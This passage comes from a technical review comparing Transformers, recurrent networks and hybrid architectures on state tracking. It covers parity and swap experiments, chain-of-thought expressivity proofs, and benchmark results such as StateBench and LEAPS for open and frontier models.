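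The models received three kinds of feedback. Some saw only the final answer. Others had to give the running total after every input token. The rest read the whole input and then wrote out all the running totals in order, as in chain of thought. The table shows the smallest number of training strings needed to learn parity, with string lengths spread evenly up to a maximum. The Transformer had six layers and the LSTM had one.

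| Feedback | Model | Up to 5 bits | Up to 10 bits | Up to 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Transformer | 37 | 549 | not learned |
| Final answer only | LSTM | 16 | 21 | 64 |
| Total after every bit | Transformer | 27 | 313 | about 2,000 |
| Total after every bit | LSTM | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Totals written out afterwards | Transformer | 36 | 198 | 744 |
| Totals written out afterwards | LSTM | 45 | 692 | about 13,400 |

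When trained on final answers alone, the Transformer needed more than a quarter of the 2,044 possible strings of 2 to 10 bits to learn the task. With strings of up to 20 bits, it failed to learn the task even when trained on nearly all of the roughly 2.1 million possible strings.

When given the running total after every bit, the LSTM learned from two strings. A 20-bit string then contains 20 examples of the same one-step rule, so a recurrent network learns more from longer strings. For addition modulo 5, the LSTM needed 153 examples when the maximum length was 5 but only 47 when it was 30. The Transformer needed 671 examples at a maximum length of 5 and about two million at 20.

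The ranking reverses in the last two rows of the table. When the totals come after the input, the model needs the bits again from the start of the string. A Transformer can look up each bit again, while an LSTM must have stored them all. This recall limit appears here on a parity task with only 20 bits. Each architecture does best in a different format, but the LSTM still does better when each uses its best one. For sums that wrap around at five and lengths up to 20, the LSTM needed 80 examples in its best format, and the Transformer needed about 1,700 in its own.

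Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call an induction bias, by analogy with mathematical induction, which extends a result from one number to the next. A recurrent network cannot return to earlier tokens, so it has to add each token's information to its state as the token arrives. This pushes it towards a one-step rule that works at every length. A Transformer can compute the answer from the whole input at once, and nothing forces it to use the same method for 10 tokens as for 11.

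To measure whether a model reuses what it learns, they compared the cost of training separate models for each length with the cost of training one model on all of them:

$$\kappa=\frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L}N^*_n}{N^*_{\mathrm{joint}}}$$

N*_n is the number of examples needed for length n alone, and N*_joint is the number needed for all lengths together. If nine separate models need 100 examples each and one joint model needs 300, then κ is 900/300 = 3, and examples of one length have helped the model learn the others. A κ of 1 means training on all lengths together saves no examples.

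For addition modulo 5, κ was about 1 or lower for Transformers in all three formats. With written-out totals it was 0.28, so a single Transformer trained on all the lengths needed about 3.6 times as many examples as separate Transformers for each length needed in total. For the LSTM and a linear RNN with full update matrices, κ was well above 1 in the first two formats and about 1 in the third. Mamba's values were much closer to the Transformer's. The same pattern appeared for permutations of five objects.

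The models that shared a solution across lengths were also the ones that generalised to inputs twice as long as any in training. No Transformer scored above 0.04 on these longer inputs in any format, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

These results answer the objection that length generalisation is an unfair test, at least for models of this size, but other objections remain. Counting training examples ignores how long each one takes to process, and the paper acknowledges that slow training has limited the use of recurrent networks. The linear RNN's full matrices also require more computation than the designs that developers use in language models. Recurrent networks also have limits on what they learn. When trained only on final answers, the LSTM failed to learn sums that wrap around at 20, even on strings of at most five numbers.

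### Larger models and 64,000 updates

The StateBench paper compares Transformers, Gated DeltaNet (GDN) and hybrids at all four levels of its hierarchy, using much larger models with 275 million parameters each. The models trained on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and were tested on sequences of up to 64,000.

The researchers generated the data so that the levels differed in little else. They started with a sequence that mixed swaps between variables with assignments of new constants. To make the self-reference version, they replaced each swap with additions that gave the variables the same values as the swap. For the overwriting version, they assigned those values directly. For the constants version, they made every assignment repeat the variable's first value. The number of variables and the positions of the assignments stayed the same.

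| Level | Transformers | GDN and hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | Learned the training lengths, failed on longer sequences | Accurate or nearly so up to 64,000 updates |
| Overwriting | Learned the training lengths, failed on longer sequences | Accurate or nearly so up to 64,000 updates |
| Self-reference | Failed on longer sequences | Accurate or nearly so up to 64,000 updates |
| Any finite tracking | Did not fully learn even the training lengths | Learned the training lengths, with only partial success beyond |

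The sequence length at which the Transformer got worse depended on its position encoding. On constants and overwriting, a model without position encodings got worse as soon as sequences exceeded the training lengths, while one with rotary encodings held up until about ten times those lengths, or roughly 2,600 updates.

The Transformer's failure on constants is the strangest result in the table. Every assignment to a variable repeats the same value, so the model only needs to find one assignment and copy its value, which is closer to recall than to state tracking. According to both C-RASP and the proofs at fixed precision, a Transformer can do this. GDN can do it with little memory because there are at most 16 variables. The Transformer's failure looks like another problem with length and position, similar to its failure to duplicate strings, and is weak evidence about state tracking. Its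 failure to learn swaps at the training lengths is much stronger evidence.

Negative eigenvalues, which let a GDN update reverse part of its state, mattered only at the top level. GDN handled swaps at up to about ten times the training lengths with negative eigenvalues, but began to fail just past the training lengths without them. It still solved the self-reference tasks without them, although earlier theory had suggested it could not. Rounding could in principle produce some periodic behaviour, but the experiments do not show that the trained models rely on it.

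The StateBench paper also reports that, at the top level, sequences with higher sensitivity were harder for the models. Curricula sometimes help networks learn sensitive functions, so the researchers tried presenting the training sequences in order of increasing sensitivity. This made almost no difference, apart from a small improvement for Transformers with rotary codes at the training lengths.

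### Swaps, recall and both together

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues trained small models on three tasks written as short pieces of code. The first is to follow swaps among five variables, the second is to look up one bit in a list, and the third, state-based recall, is to use the result of the swaps to choose which bit to look up. They trained GDN and hybrid models with and without negative eigenvalues. For the tasks with swaps, the training data also included statements that revealed the state along the way. The table gives accuracy on the hardest setting, with 128 swaps, 128 bits or both.

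| Model | Swaps (guessing: 20%) | Recall (guessing: 50%) | State-based recall (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | fell rapidly as swaps increased | nearly perfect | fell as difficulty increased |
| GDN | nearly perfect | 68% | fell as difficulty increased |
| GDN without negative eigenvalues | 22% | 67% | similarly weak |
| Hybrid | nearly perfect | 100% | nearly perfect |
| Hybrid without negative eigenvalues | 36% | 100% | 57% |

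The results match the proofs closely, since only the model with both attention and negative eigenvalues does the combined task. A hybrid without negative eigenvalues keeps its recall but loses most of its ability to follow swaps. Adding recurrent layers to a Transformer is therefore not enough to fix its weakness at this task.

Limited storage capacity alone cannot explain GDN's poor recall, because even one small head has ample room for 128 bits. More likely, the stored values interfere with one another, or the model does not learn a good way to store them.

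Results for GDN without negative eigenvalues differ between the two studies. In StateBench it learned the hardest level at the training lengths of up to 256 updates, but in the *Olmo Hybrid* experiment it performed close to chance at 64 swaps. The difference in tasks may explain this. StateBench mixes swaps with assignments of new constants, which make part of the earlier history irrelevant. The *Olmo Hybrid* task contains only swaps, so an error at any point can survive to the end.

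Transformers also did better than recurrent models when Jelassi and colleagues (2024) trained both to copy strings. They learned more efficiently and generalised better to longer strings. This seems to conflict with Transformers' poor duplication score in the Chomsky hierarchy study. Both results make sense if attention copies well only when its position codes carry over to longer inputs. Recurrent networks have no position codes to fix, and they struggle to copy because their state is limited in size.

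### What training on a single task leaves out

All these models were trained only on the task. The StateBench paper used the amount of data usually considered optimal for a language model of the same size, which at the standard 20 tokens per parameter is about 5.5 billion tokens of variable assignments for each model. Such sequences appear only occasionally in a language model's training data, among everything else it has to learn.

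If a Transformer cannot learn swaps when trained on nothing else, a Transformer of similar size and depth is unlikely to learn them from ordinary text. This may not hold for deeper models, because deeper Transformers handled much longer sequences in the A5 experiments, which also trained models only on the task.

Success on a synthetic task is less informative. If a small GDN learns swaps from billions of tokens of swaps, this shows that the architecture can represent them and that training can find a solution, but not that pretraining on text would find it. Pretrained GDN models of the same size scored at chance on StateBench's hardest level. The same caution applies to the Transformer's success at recall, although text probably requires a language model to repeat names and phrases far more often than to follow swaps.

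The choice of inputs also favours recurrent models. When bits or swaps are random, nearly every update affects the answer, which is the worst case for a Transformer. In StateBench, changing a variable's value could affect the result at a median of about 75% of the steps in the two harder levels, but at only 8% in the two easier ones. Real text often restates facts, and writers rarely expect readers to follow a hundred updates without a reminder. Experiments on synthetic data cannot show how often real text resembles the harder levels.

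Several studies also report the best of 5, 10 or 15 runs. This is a sensible way to test whether an architecture can learn a task at all, but a developer who trains one very large model cannot pick the best of several runs.

### Where low sensitivity helps

The bias that makes parity hard for Transformers, a preference for low-sensitivity functions, can be useful elsewhere. Hahn and Rofin demonstrated this bias with random functions on ten bits, which have no pattern to discover. They trained Transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, then used the trained models to label all 1,024. The resulting functions had lower average sensitivity than the true ones, and the effect was stronger with less training data. They also corresponded to flatter solutions than the true functions did, as Hahn and Rofin's theory predicts.

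This experiment was a replication of a 2023 result by Bhattamishra, Patel, Kanade and Blunsom, who compared Transformers with LSTMs. Both tended to learn functions of low sensitivity first, but Transformers settled on less sensitive functions than LSTMs did. Even before training, when their weights were random, Transformers had lower sensitivity than LSTMs.

The 2023 study found that this helps with sparse functions, which depend on only a few of the input bits. One example is the parity of three particular bits in a 40-bit string. Its sensitivity is 3 however long the string is, so it avoids the difficulty with full parity. A Transformer can attend to the three positions and ignore the rest.

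Transformers also learned sparse functions almost perfectly when some of the training labels were wrong, while LSTMs fitted the errors and generalised poorly. A wrong label gives a string a different answer from its neighbours, so a model has to become more sensitive to small changes in its input to reproduce many such labels. LSTMs do this more easily than Transformers, just as they fit parity more easily.

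Much of language seems to have this sparse form. The choice between "is" and "are" usually depends on a single earlier noun, even in a long document. Hahn and Rofin suggest that Transformers generalise well to the extent that real data has bounded sensitivity, but caution that a preference for low sensitivity will not always help. It should help a model make a verb agree with its subject, but make it worse at predicting the output of a program in which every line changes the result.

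## Letting a Transformer write out its steps

The limits described so far apply to a Transformer that must answer as soon as it has read the input. A language model can also write intermediate steps before answering, which is known as chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so a result from the top layer feeds back into the bottom layer. This gives the model a loop that its layers lack, with the written text acting as a recurrent state.

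*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes writing a token as resetting that token's depth to zero. Once the model has written down a state, even its first layer can read it. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls the result a greater "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the number of steps.

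### Parity with a running total

To find the parity of 10110100, the model can write the parity so far after each bit, using 1 for odd and 0 for even.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit looked up | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Previous total | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total written | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each new total depends on only two bits, so each step has a sensitivity of 2 regardless of the string's length. Only finding the right bit to look up gets harder as the string grows.

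Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show how a Transformer can do this. At step k, one head averages over the start token and the tokens written so far, counting the start token as 1 and the others as 0, and obtains 1/k. Each input position j obtains 1/j in a similar way. Layer normalisation then turns such fractions into vectors of length 1:

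$$\phi(x,y)=\frac{(x,\,y,\,-x,\,-y)}{\sqrt{2x^2+2y^2}}$$

The dot product of the vectors for 1/k and 1/j is 1 if k = j and less than 1 otherwise, so a second head can select bit k. A feed-forward network then looks up the next state in a table. The same construction works for any system with finitely many states, such as the 120 arrangements of five objects. It takes n + 1 steps for n inputs.

The construction assumes idealised attention that always selects the position with the highest score. At step 1,000, the scores of positions 999 and 1,000 differ by only about 5 × 10⁻¹³, so ordinary attention can't separate them unless the model magnifies the scores enormously. A trained model would have to find the right bit another way, for instance through its position codes.

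### What more steps make possible

The gain depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length n.

| Number of steps | What a Transformer of fixed depth can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Little or nothing more |
| Proportional to n | Any finite tracking, including swaps of five objects |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
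| Unlimited | Anything that a computer can compute |

The second row follows from a counting argument by Li and colleagues. For an input of 1,000 tokens, log₂ n is about ten, and ten binary tokens can form only 1,024 sequences. A circuit can try all of them at once and keep the one consistent with the model's own predictions, so it needs no extra depth. With 1,000 binary tokens there are 2^1000 sequences, which is too many to try at once. Merrill and Sabharwal proved a slightly looser limit for a logarithmic number of steps, and they knew of no reasoning problem on which so few steps would help.

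For larger numbers of steps, Li and colleagues let each token stand for one gate of a circuit. The position code specifies which gate comes next and where its two inputs are. Attention fetches the two values, and the feed-forward network computes the gate's output. A circuit with a million gates therefore takes about a million steps, whatever its depth. This proof uses different position codes for each input length, while Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses the same weights for every length. Kolaitis and Sengupta list the result in the last row, and it holds even for hard attention.

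Feng and colleagues proved that a Transformer with five layers and a fixed width can evaluate arithmetic expressions of any length by simplifying one operation per line, and that four layers are enough to solve systems of linear equations step by step. Both results use arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number, which avoids rounding. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no Transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can give the answers directly. They also proved that recurrent networks of fixed size cannot solve either task in the same written format, likely because every line has to copy the unfinished part of the problem, which requires recall. Written steps can therefore help a Transformer more than they help a pure recurrent model.

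At fixed precision, the benefit of written steps doesn't depend on any conjecture, since a Transformer provably cannot compute parity without them but can with n steps. Chen, Peng and Wu proved an unconditional benefit of a different kind, which *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes. They showed that a model with L layers cannot apply a certain chain of functions in one pass if

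$$H\,d\,p\le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where H is the number of heads, d their dimension and p the precision in bits. With one layer, eight heads of dimension 64 and 16-bit numbers, the left side is 8,192, so the theorem applies only to prompts of at least 2^208 tokens. It settles a question of principle but does not predict where any real model will fail.

### Whether training finds the steps

A chain of thought also gives the model more feedback in training, so the extra labels alone might explain better results. Li and colleagues tested this by training some models to predict the same intermediate answers without feeding those answers back in as input. On rearrangements of five objects, shallow models trained this way still failed, while models that could read their earlier steps succeeded. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing. On addition that wraps around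 at seven, the extra labels alone were enough for moderately long inputs, which fits the theory because that task is in TC0.

Kim and Suzuki (2025), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied how a Transformer learns the parity of an unknown subset of the input bits. The model must discover which bits count, and there are about 1.8 × 10^18 ways to choose 32 bits out of 64. On random strings, the parities of two different subsets agree half the time, even if the subsets differ in a single bit, so a nearly correct guess scores no better than a bad one. Kim and Suzuki proved that training on final answers alone can therefore make almost no progress in a reasonable number of updates if the gradients contain small errors.

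The task becomes easy when the training data includes the parities of pairs of bits, then of pairs of those results, and so on. There are 2,016 possible pairs among 64 bits, and only the correct pair matches its label every time. A single weight update is enough to direct attention to the right positions at every step. This requires teacher forcing, in which the model reads the correct earlier steps during training instead of its own attempts.

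The model in the proof gets a good deal of help. Kim and Suzuki fixed the feed-forward network in advance so that it computes the parity of any two values, and the labels show how to break up the problem, so the model only has to learn where to attend. They also trained one-layer models on 100,000 strings of 64 bits. When the task was to find the parity of a 32-bit subset, a model trained only on final answers learned nothing. A model that trained on its own steps improved at the early ones but never gave useful final answers, because each mistake corrupted the steps after it. Models solved the task when trained with teacher forcing, or with a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones were reliable.

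Ordinary parity depends on every bit, so a model doesn't have to discover which subset matters. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain that parity is hard instead because its high sensitivity requires sharp solutions. They note that Hahn and Rofin found much less sharpness when a model wrote out the running totals.

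A Transformer that learns the steps may still fail on longer inputs. Feng and colleagues' models generalised, but *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) points out that their arithmetic test went only from 15 operands to 18. On inputs twice the training length, Transformers in Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments did little better than guessing, even though they wrote out every running total. Such a model could learn a one-step rule, but it may instead learn a way of finding the next bit that works only at positions seen in training.

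### How many steps are necessary

Writing out a running total for parity takes one token per input bit. Amiri and colleagues proved that, with hard attention to single positions, no method can shorten this by more than a constant factor. They extended Hahn's proof, in which fixing a small share of the input leaves every vector dependent on at most c of the remaining bits. In a model with H heads and L layers, fixing at most cHL more bits then determines any one written token. If the chain is much shorter than the input, fixing bits this way determines every token and the final answer while many bits are still free. Parity depends on every bit, so such a short chain cannot compute it.

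The same argument covers other tasks:

- Any task with finitely many states needs either no written steps or a number proportional to the input length.
- Finding the middle digit of a product of two n-digit binary numbers takes at least on the order of n steps. The school method takes about n² steps, but Amiri and colleagues give one that takes about n log n, or roughly 10,000 instead of a million for 1,000 digits.
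- Finding the median of n numbers also takes a number of steps proportional to n.

These bounds describe how the chain must grow with the input, but their constants are too loose to give the minimum length for a particular string. In training runs on strings of up to 500 bits, Amiri and colleagues found that models still worked when they wrote only every third total, which shortens the chain for 500 bits to about 167 tokens. With larger gaps, the models failed. Other kinds of attention might allow shorter chains, since soft attention can compute parity with no steps if its numbers are precise enough. It is an open problem whether models can learn to use any chain that grows more slowly than the input.

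The counting argument also explains why Steifer's bound for soft attention at fixed precision is weaker, at some power of the input length n. A circuit can replace a chain of S tokens by trying every possible chain, which makes it exponentially large in S. Fixed-depth circuits for parity must be exponentially large in a power of n, so S cannot be much smaller than that power. The hybrid in Steifer's proof doesn't need such a long chain because it computes the parity while it reads the input. The task in that proof combines parity with recall, and a practical counterpart would be listing all the events in a server log that happened while a user was logged in.

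Researchers have also studied how efficiently written steps can carry out a whole algorithm. Earlier proofs had the Transformer imitate a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that moves along a tape one cell at a time. A program that takes t operations on an ordinary computer may then need about t² tokens. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) has the Transformer imitate the ordinary computer directly. The Transformer writes each change to memory as an address and a value, so attention can later retrieve the value by its address.

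Sorting 1,000 items takes about 10,000 operations on numbers of about 14 bits. Leaving out constant factors, the older method could need 100 million tokens and the new one about 140,000. With a fixed alphabet the new method is close to the best possible, because writing a 14-bit number in binary takes 14 tokens. (A language model with 100,000 different tokens could write such a number as a single token.)

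In Li and colleagues' proof, an ordinary Transformer needs a width that grows slowly with the input to reach this efficiency. A hybrid with just one linear RNN layer can keep its width fixed, and so can a Transformer that feeds back vectors instead of tokens. Li and colleagues did not prove that an ordinary Transformer of fixed width must be less efficient, so this is weaker evidence for hybrids than Steifer's result.

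### Blank tokens and repeated layers

A Transformer that writes out its steps can't compute them in parallel, because it must finish each token before starting the next. Two other remedies preserve parallelism. One is to add blank tokens to the input, which gives the model more positions at which to compute. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025), the model uses each blank token to check one combination of input positions. Checking every pair among 1,000 tokens takes a million blank tokens, which the model can process in parallel. But the blanks add width without adding depth, so the model stays within TC0.

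Blank tokens also do little for parity in practice. Amiri and colleagues replaced the running totals with dots and found that the dots helped far less, even when they greatly outnumbered the bits. They also proved that, with hard attention to single positions, the number of dots needed would grow faster than any power of the input length. The model therefore needs the content of the written steps as well as the extra computation.

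The other remedy is to run the same layers several times before predicting a token, which adds depth without adding weights. The proofs about depth showed that about log₂ n repetitions of a suitable block are enough for any finite tracking task. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that combining this repetition with blank tokens lets a Transformer solve harder problems too, such as deciding whether two points in a network are connected.

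Mozer and colleagues' objection about depth still applies, since a long enough input will need more than any fixed number of repetitions. It matters less when the model can merge updates in pairs, because ten extra repetitions then let it handle inputs about a thousand times longer. The objection is stronger for updates that cannot be merged into a compact form.

| Remedy | Finite tracking at every length? | Sequential work for 1,000 updates | Available in ordinary pretraining? |
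|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | Yes | About 1,000 full passes | Only where the text contains the steps |
| Blank tokens | No, if TC0 and NC1 differ | One pass | Yes |
| Repeated layers | Yes, if repetitions grow with log n | One pass with about ten repetitions | Yes |
| GDN layers with negative eigenvalues | Yes | One pass | Yes |

Repeating layers has had mixed results on language. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment by Saunshi and colleagues that compared a block of 12 layers, run twice, with 24 separate layers. Both models trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped model scored higher on mathematical word problems, at 34.3 against 29.3. Its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was worse, at 7.90 against 7.40, which is a difference in loss of about 0.065 nats per token. The looped model had half as many distinct layers in which to store what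 it learned, which may explain its higher loss. The result also shows that a model can be better at multi-step problems and worse at predicting text, so neither measure can replace the other.

Saunshi and colleagues also proved that m repetitions can reproduce m steps of a chain of thought. As Le and colleagues point out, the construction in that proof widens the model and adds m token positions and more attention heads, so the repetitions alone do not account for the result.

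### Pretraining and long tasks

In pretraining, a Transformer predicts every token of a text in one parallel pass. Each prediction uses the true earlier tokens, and the model cannot insert steps of its own. If a program's output depends on 500 swaps, the model has to predict it using only its layers, unless the text shows the intermediate states. Some texts do, such as worked solutions and logs that print a variable after each change, and training on these amounts to teacher forcing. On texts that don't, chain of thought cannot reduce the loss. Chain of thought is a good answer to the claim that Transformers cannot track state at all, but it doesn't show whether recurrent layers would make them better at modelling text.

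Mozer and colleagues call written reasoning a "cop out" for inferences that people make automatically, such as which meaning of "bank" applies in a story. This is reasonable as a description of human thought, but a user who needs a correct answer has less reason to care how the model reaches it. The practical objection is that writing one token per input token doubles the sequence length, which doubles the keys and values that attention must store and roughly quadruples the comparisons it makes. The model must also generate the new tokens one at a time, whereas a recurrent layer would have updated its state while reading the input.

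Longer chains are also more likely to contain a mistake. Suppose a model gets each running total right 99.9% of the time, given the previous one, and its errors are independent. It then completes 1,000 steps without an error only 37% of the time. Because two errors cancel in parity, its final answer is right 57% of the time, slightly better than guessing. If each step were 99.99% accurate, the final answer would be right 91% of the time.

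Recurrent states can also accumulate errors. For example, if a GDN layer swaps two entries imperfectly, the difference between them fades. When a model writes out its steps, each total is exactly 0 or 1, so small numerical errors disappear at each step. The model can also reread its work and correct mistakes, although this takes more tokens.

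## Tests of pretrained models

The models in the synthetic experiments were trained only on the task, whereas a general-purpose language model has to learn state tracking from ordinary text, if it learns it at all. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, released the broadest test of this, StateBench, in November 2026. Ai2's announcement, *StateBench* (2026), gives the example of a mystery novel in which John hands Mary the knife just before a murder, so a reader who misses the handover will suspect the wrong person.

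StateBench has four levels of difficulty: constants, overwriting, self-reference and any finite tracking. Problems at the last level mix swaps with new constants. Each problem gives starting values for 2 to 16 variables, followed by up to 64,000 updates. A problem at the last level contains at most 64 new constants, so almost every update in the longest sequences is a swap.

The same sequence of updates appears in six formats. One is code with whole numbers, and four others describe spreadsheet cells, painted cubes, status lights or people moving between rooms. The sixth imitates RULER, a popular test of recall in long texts, by hiding "magic numbers" in an essay. In the format with people and rooms, a swap takes three sentences. For example, Alice starts in the canteen and Carol starts in the studio. Taylor moves to Alice's location, Alice moves to Carol's, and Carol moves to Taylor's. Alice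 and Carol have changed places, with Taylor serving only as temporary storage.

### Open models

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports results for two open models with seven billion parameters each. Olmo 3 is a Transformer, and Olmo Hybrid combines attention with Gated DeltaNet (GDN) layers that have negative eigenvalues. The researchers also pretrained smaller models on the same dataset. Each question had five possible final states to choose from, so guessing scores 20%.

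| Level | Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | Did well | Did well, except that the 275-million-parameter Transformer fell to chance beyond its pretraining lengths |
| Overwriting | About 90%, and lower on longer texts | Got worse even within the pretraining lengths |
| Self-reference | Not reliable | Not reliable |
| Any finite tracking | At chance at every length | At chance at every length |

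The bottom row matters most for the case against Transformers. The proofs show that GDN layers like those in Olmo Hybrid can follow swaps in sequences of any length. Small hybrids trained on swaps learned to follow them at the training lengths, but only partly succeeded on longer sequences. Olmo Hybrid did no better than guessing, so ordinary pretraining did not teach it to follow swaps even though its layers can.

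Limited depth doesn't explain the Transformer's failure either. The shortest StateBench sequences have about ten updates. In the A5 experiments, six-layer Transformers learned to follow 23 updates, and Olmo 3 7B has 32 layers. Both models therefore failed on problems their architectures should be able to solve. A model that had never learned the task would produce the same scores whatever its architecture, so this result cannot confirm the theoretical limit on Transformers.

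Pretrained Transformers can learn to track state if their training requires it. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained or fine-tuned Transformer language models to compose permutations and found that the models learned one of two mechanisms for the task. Training on ordinary text probably does little to develop either mechanism, because such text often restates facts that a model would otherwise have to track.

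Architecture made a difference among the smallest models. The 275-million-parameter Transformer failed on long sequences of constants, while the GDN and hybrid models of the same size did well. On overwriting, the small GDN model scored about 50% on texts longer than any in its training, among the best results at those lengths. According to the StateBench paper, however, task level, sequence length and model size mattered most overall.

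### The effect of format

The scores above are each model's best result across the six formats. This choice strengthens the finding about swaps, because a model that fails even in its best format probably lacks the skill. It also means that the 90% on overwriting is higher than a typical user would see.

Small models scored close to 100% on constants in the RULER format but close to chance when the same sequences described spreadsheet cells. The seven-billion-parameter models also handled longer sequences in the RULER format. The underlying problem is the same, so the difference must come from the wording. Attention may match RULER's distinctive names, such as "hollow" and "crimson", more easily than "cell B1" and "cell D1". The training data may also have included more text like RULER's.

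The effect makes architectures harder to compare, because a model that scores 20 points higher than another on spreadsheets may track state better or may just be more familiar with spreadsheets. Models trained directly on StateBench sequences had a chance to learn the wording, which partly explains why they did so much better than pretrained models of the same size.

### Attention glitches

On the flip-flop task, a trained Transformer occasionally gives an older value instead of the last one written. In 2023 Liu, Ash and colleagues called these errors "attention glitches" and suggested that they could explain some cases in which a language model contradicts its input.

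The newer StateBench also tests this skill, since every task at its overwriting level reduces to a combination of flip-flops. The open models still make these errors, and even the best of them get about one problem in ten wrong. Olmo Hybrid did about as badly as Olmo 3, even though a GDN layer can replace an old value with a new one exactly. So among pretrained models of this size, errors on overwritten values are not limited to those that use only attention. The larger commercial models do well on these problems, so such errors are now weak evidence against the strongest language models.

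### Frontier models

The researchers also tested four commercial models: Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna. These models had to write out the final state, so chance accuracy is close to zero. All four did well on constants and overwriting. On self-reference and swaps, their accuracy declined as the inputs grew and reached chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

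The longest StateBench prompts use about 15 tokens per update. At that rate, the models failed completely somewhere between 700 and 4,300 updates. Few people could follow that many swaps without notes, but a short computer program could do it instantly.

Long inputs alone can't explain the failure, since the same models handled the two easier levels with the same numbers of variables and updates. It is much harder to tell whether self-attention is responsible. The StateBench paper does not state how much reasoning the models could do, how many tokens they could write or whether they had tools. Each of these could change the result:

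- A model that writes ten tokens per update needs 40,000 tokens to follow 4,000 updates. If its limit is lower, it has to guess or take shortcuts.
- A model with enough tokens can still slip. To finish 4,000 updates without a mistake half the time, it can make only about one error in every 5,800 updates.
- A model that can run code could write a program to read the updates and apply them, and its own ability to track state would hardly matter.

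The finding therefore shows that these models are unreliable at long chains of updates under unknown conditions. It doesn't show what they can do with unlimited written steps or in a single pass, which is the case the proofs about Transformers cover.

Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) describe their settings more fully in *LEAPS*. They tested slightly older models from the same three companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, at medium reasoning effort, and told the models not to rely on code. One task describes 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls. After a long series of swaps, the model must say where the three balls on one table are. Random guessing would locate about one ball in five.

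With inputs of 512,000 tokens, the commercial models often did no better than simple baselines on this task, and sometimes did worse. The same was true when they had to track piles of coins or the orders in a simulated market. The baseline for the coin task repeats the starting numbers. The same models scored nearly perfectly on standard recall tests at that length. Each task had 50 problems, enough to show a large gap but not to rank the models precisely.

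The cup task also requires recall. If each swap takes about 13 tokens, the input describes some 39,000 swaps, of which only about 390 concern the table in question. The model must find those 390 and apply them in order. Nine in ten swaps move at least one ball, so missing even one will usually make the answer wrong. A low score could therefore come from poor tracking, incomplete recall, or both.

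Yen and colleagues also varied how many tokens open models could write before answering. Raising the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 sometimes improved performance, but it levelled off between 16,000 and 32,000. They concluded that more thinking is not enough. This holds for the limits they tested, but some models went through the swaps one at a time until they ran out of tokens, and copying out every swap in a 128,000-token input takes about four times the largest limit. A model that first picked out the 100 or so relevant swaps would need far fewer tokens, so poor strategy may have held these models back as much as poor memory.

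Some errors occur even on short problems. *PermuFormer* (2026) reports a test in which Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 150 problems about rearrangements of 5, 8 or 11 objects. All three reached only moderate accuracy, with no token limit and no tools. Gemini sometimes wrote more than 10,000 tokens per answer. The models had only a written explanation of the notation used in the problems, so some of the errors may reflect trouble with the notation.

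None of these tests compares frontier models that differ only in architecture. *LEAPS* includes open hybrids, such as Nemotron 3 Nano, which mixes attention with Mamba layers. At 128,000 tokens, even the strongest open models did about as well as the simple baselines or worse, despite scoring above 90% on recall. The open models also differ in size, data and later training, so it is hard to tell from their scores what the recurrent layers contributed.

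### Counting letters in words

In 2024 many users noticed that chatbots miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". The error is more likely to come from tokenisation, the step that splits text into tokens before the network processes it, than from an inability to count. People often cite it as proof that language models cannot count, and it looks like a small version of the tasks in this debate.

A tokeniser might split "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives one vector for each piece, and the input doesn't list the letters. To count the r's, the model must have learned that "str" contains one, "aw" none and "berry" two. Writers rarely state such facts, because they have no reason to explain how a common word is spelled.

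The counting itself is easy for attention at this length. If each of the ten letters is a separate token, a head that averages over them can compute the fraction that are r's. That fraction is 30% here, compared with 20% for two r's and 40% for four, and a small feed-forward network can distinguish these values. The rounding and length problems described earlier become serious only in much longer strings.

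Repeating a letter-counting question with spaces between the word's letters can separate spelling errors from counting errors. A model that is right about "s t r a w b e r r y" and wrong about "strawberry" can count but hasn't learned the spelling, while a model that fails on both has a problem with counting. Asking the model to spell the word before it counts is less informative, because the written letters help with both problems.

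A recurrent model with the same tokeniser receives the same three pieces and has to learn the same spellings, so errors on ordinary words aren't evidence for either architecture. A fair test of counting would use long strings in which every item is its own token, as the synthetic experiments do.

### How often real code needs state tracking

Failures on hundreds of swaps matter less if real tasks never require anything similar. The StateBench paper addresses this by measuring sensitivity in CruxEval's short Python functions. For each function, the researchers followed the program's path on the given input, wrote out any loops as separate steps, and found the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the output.

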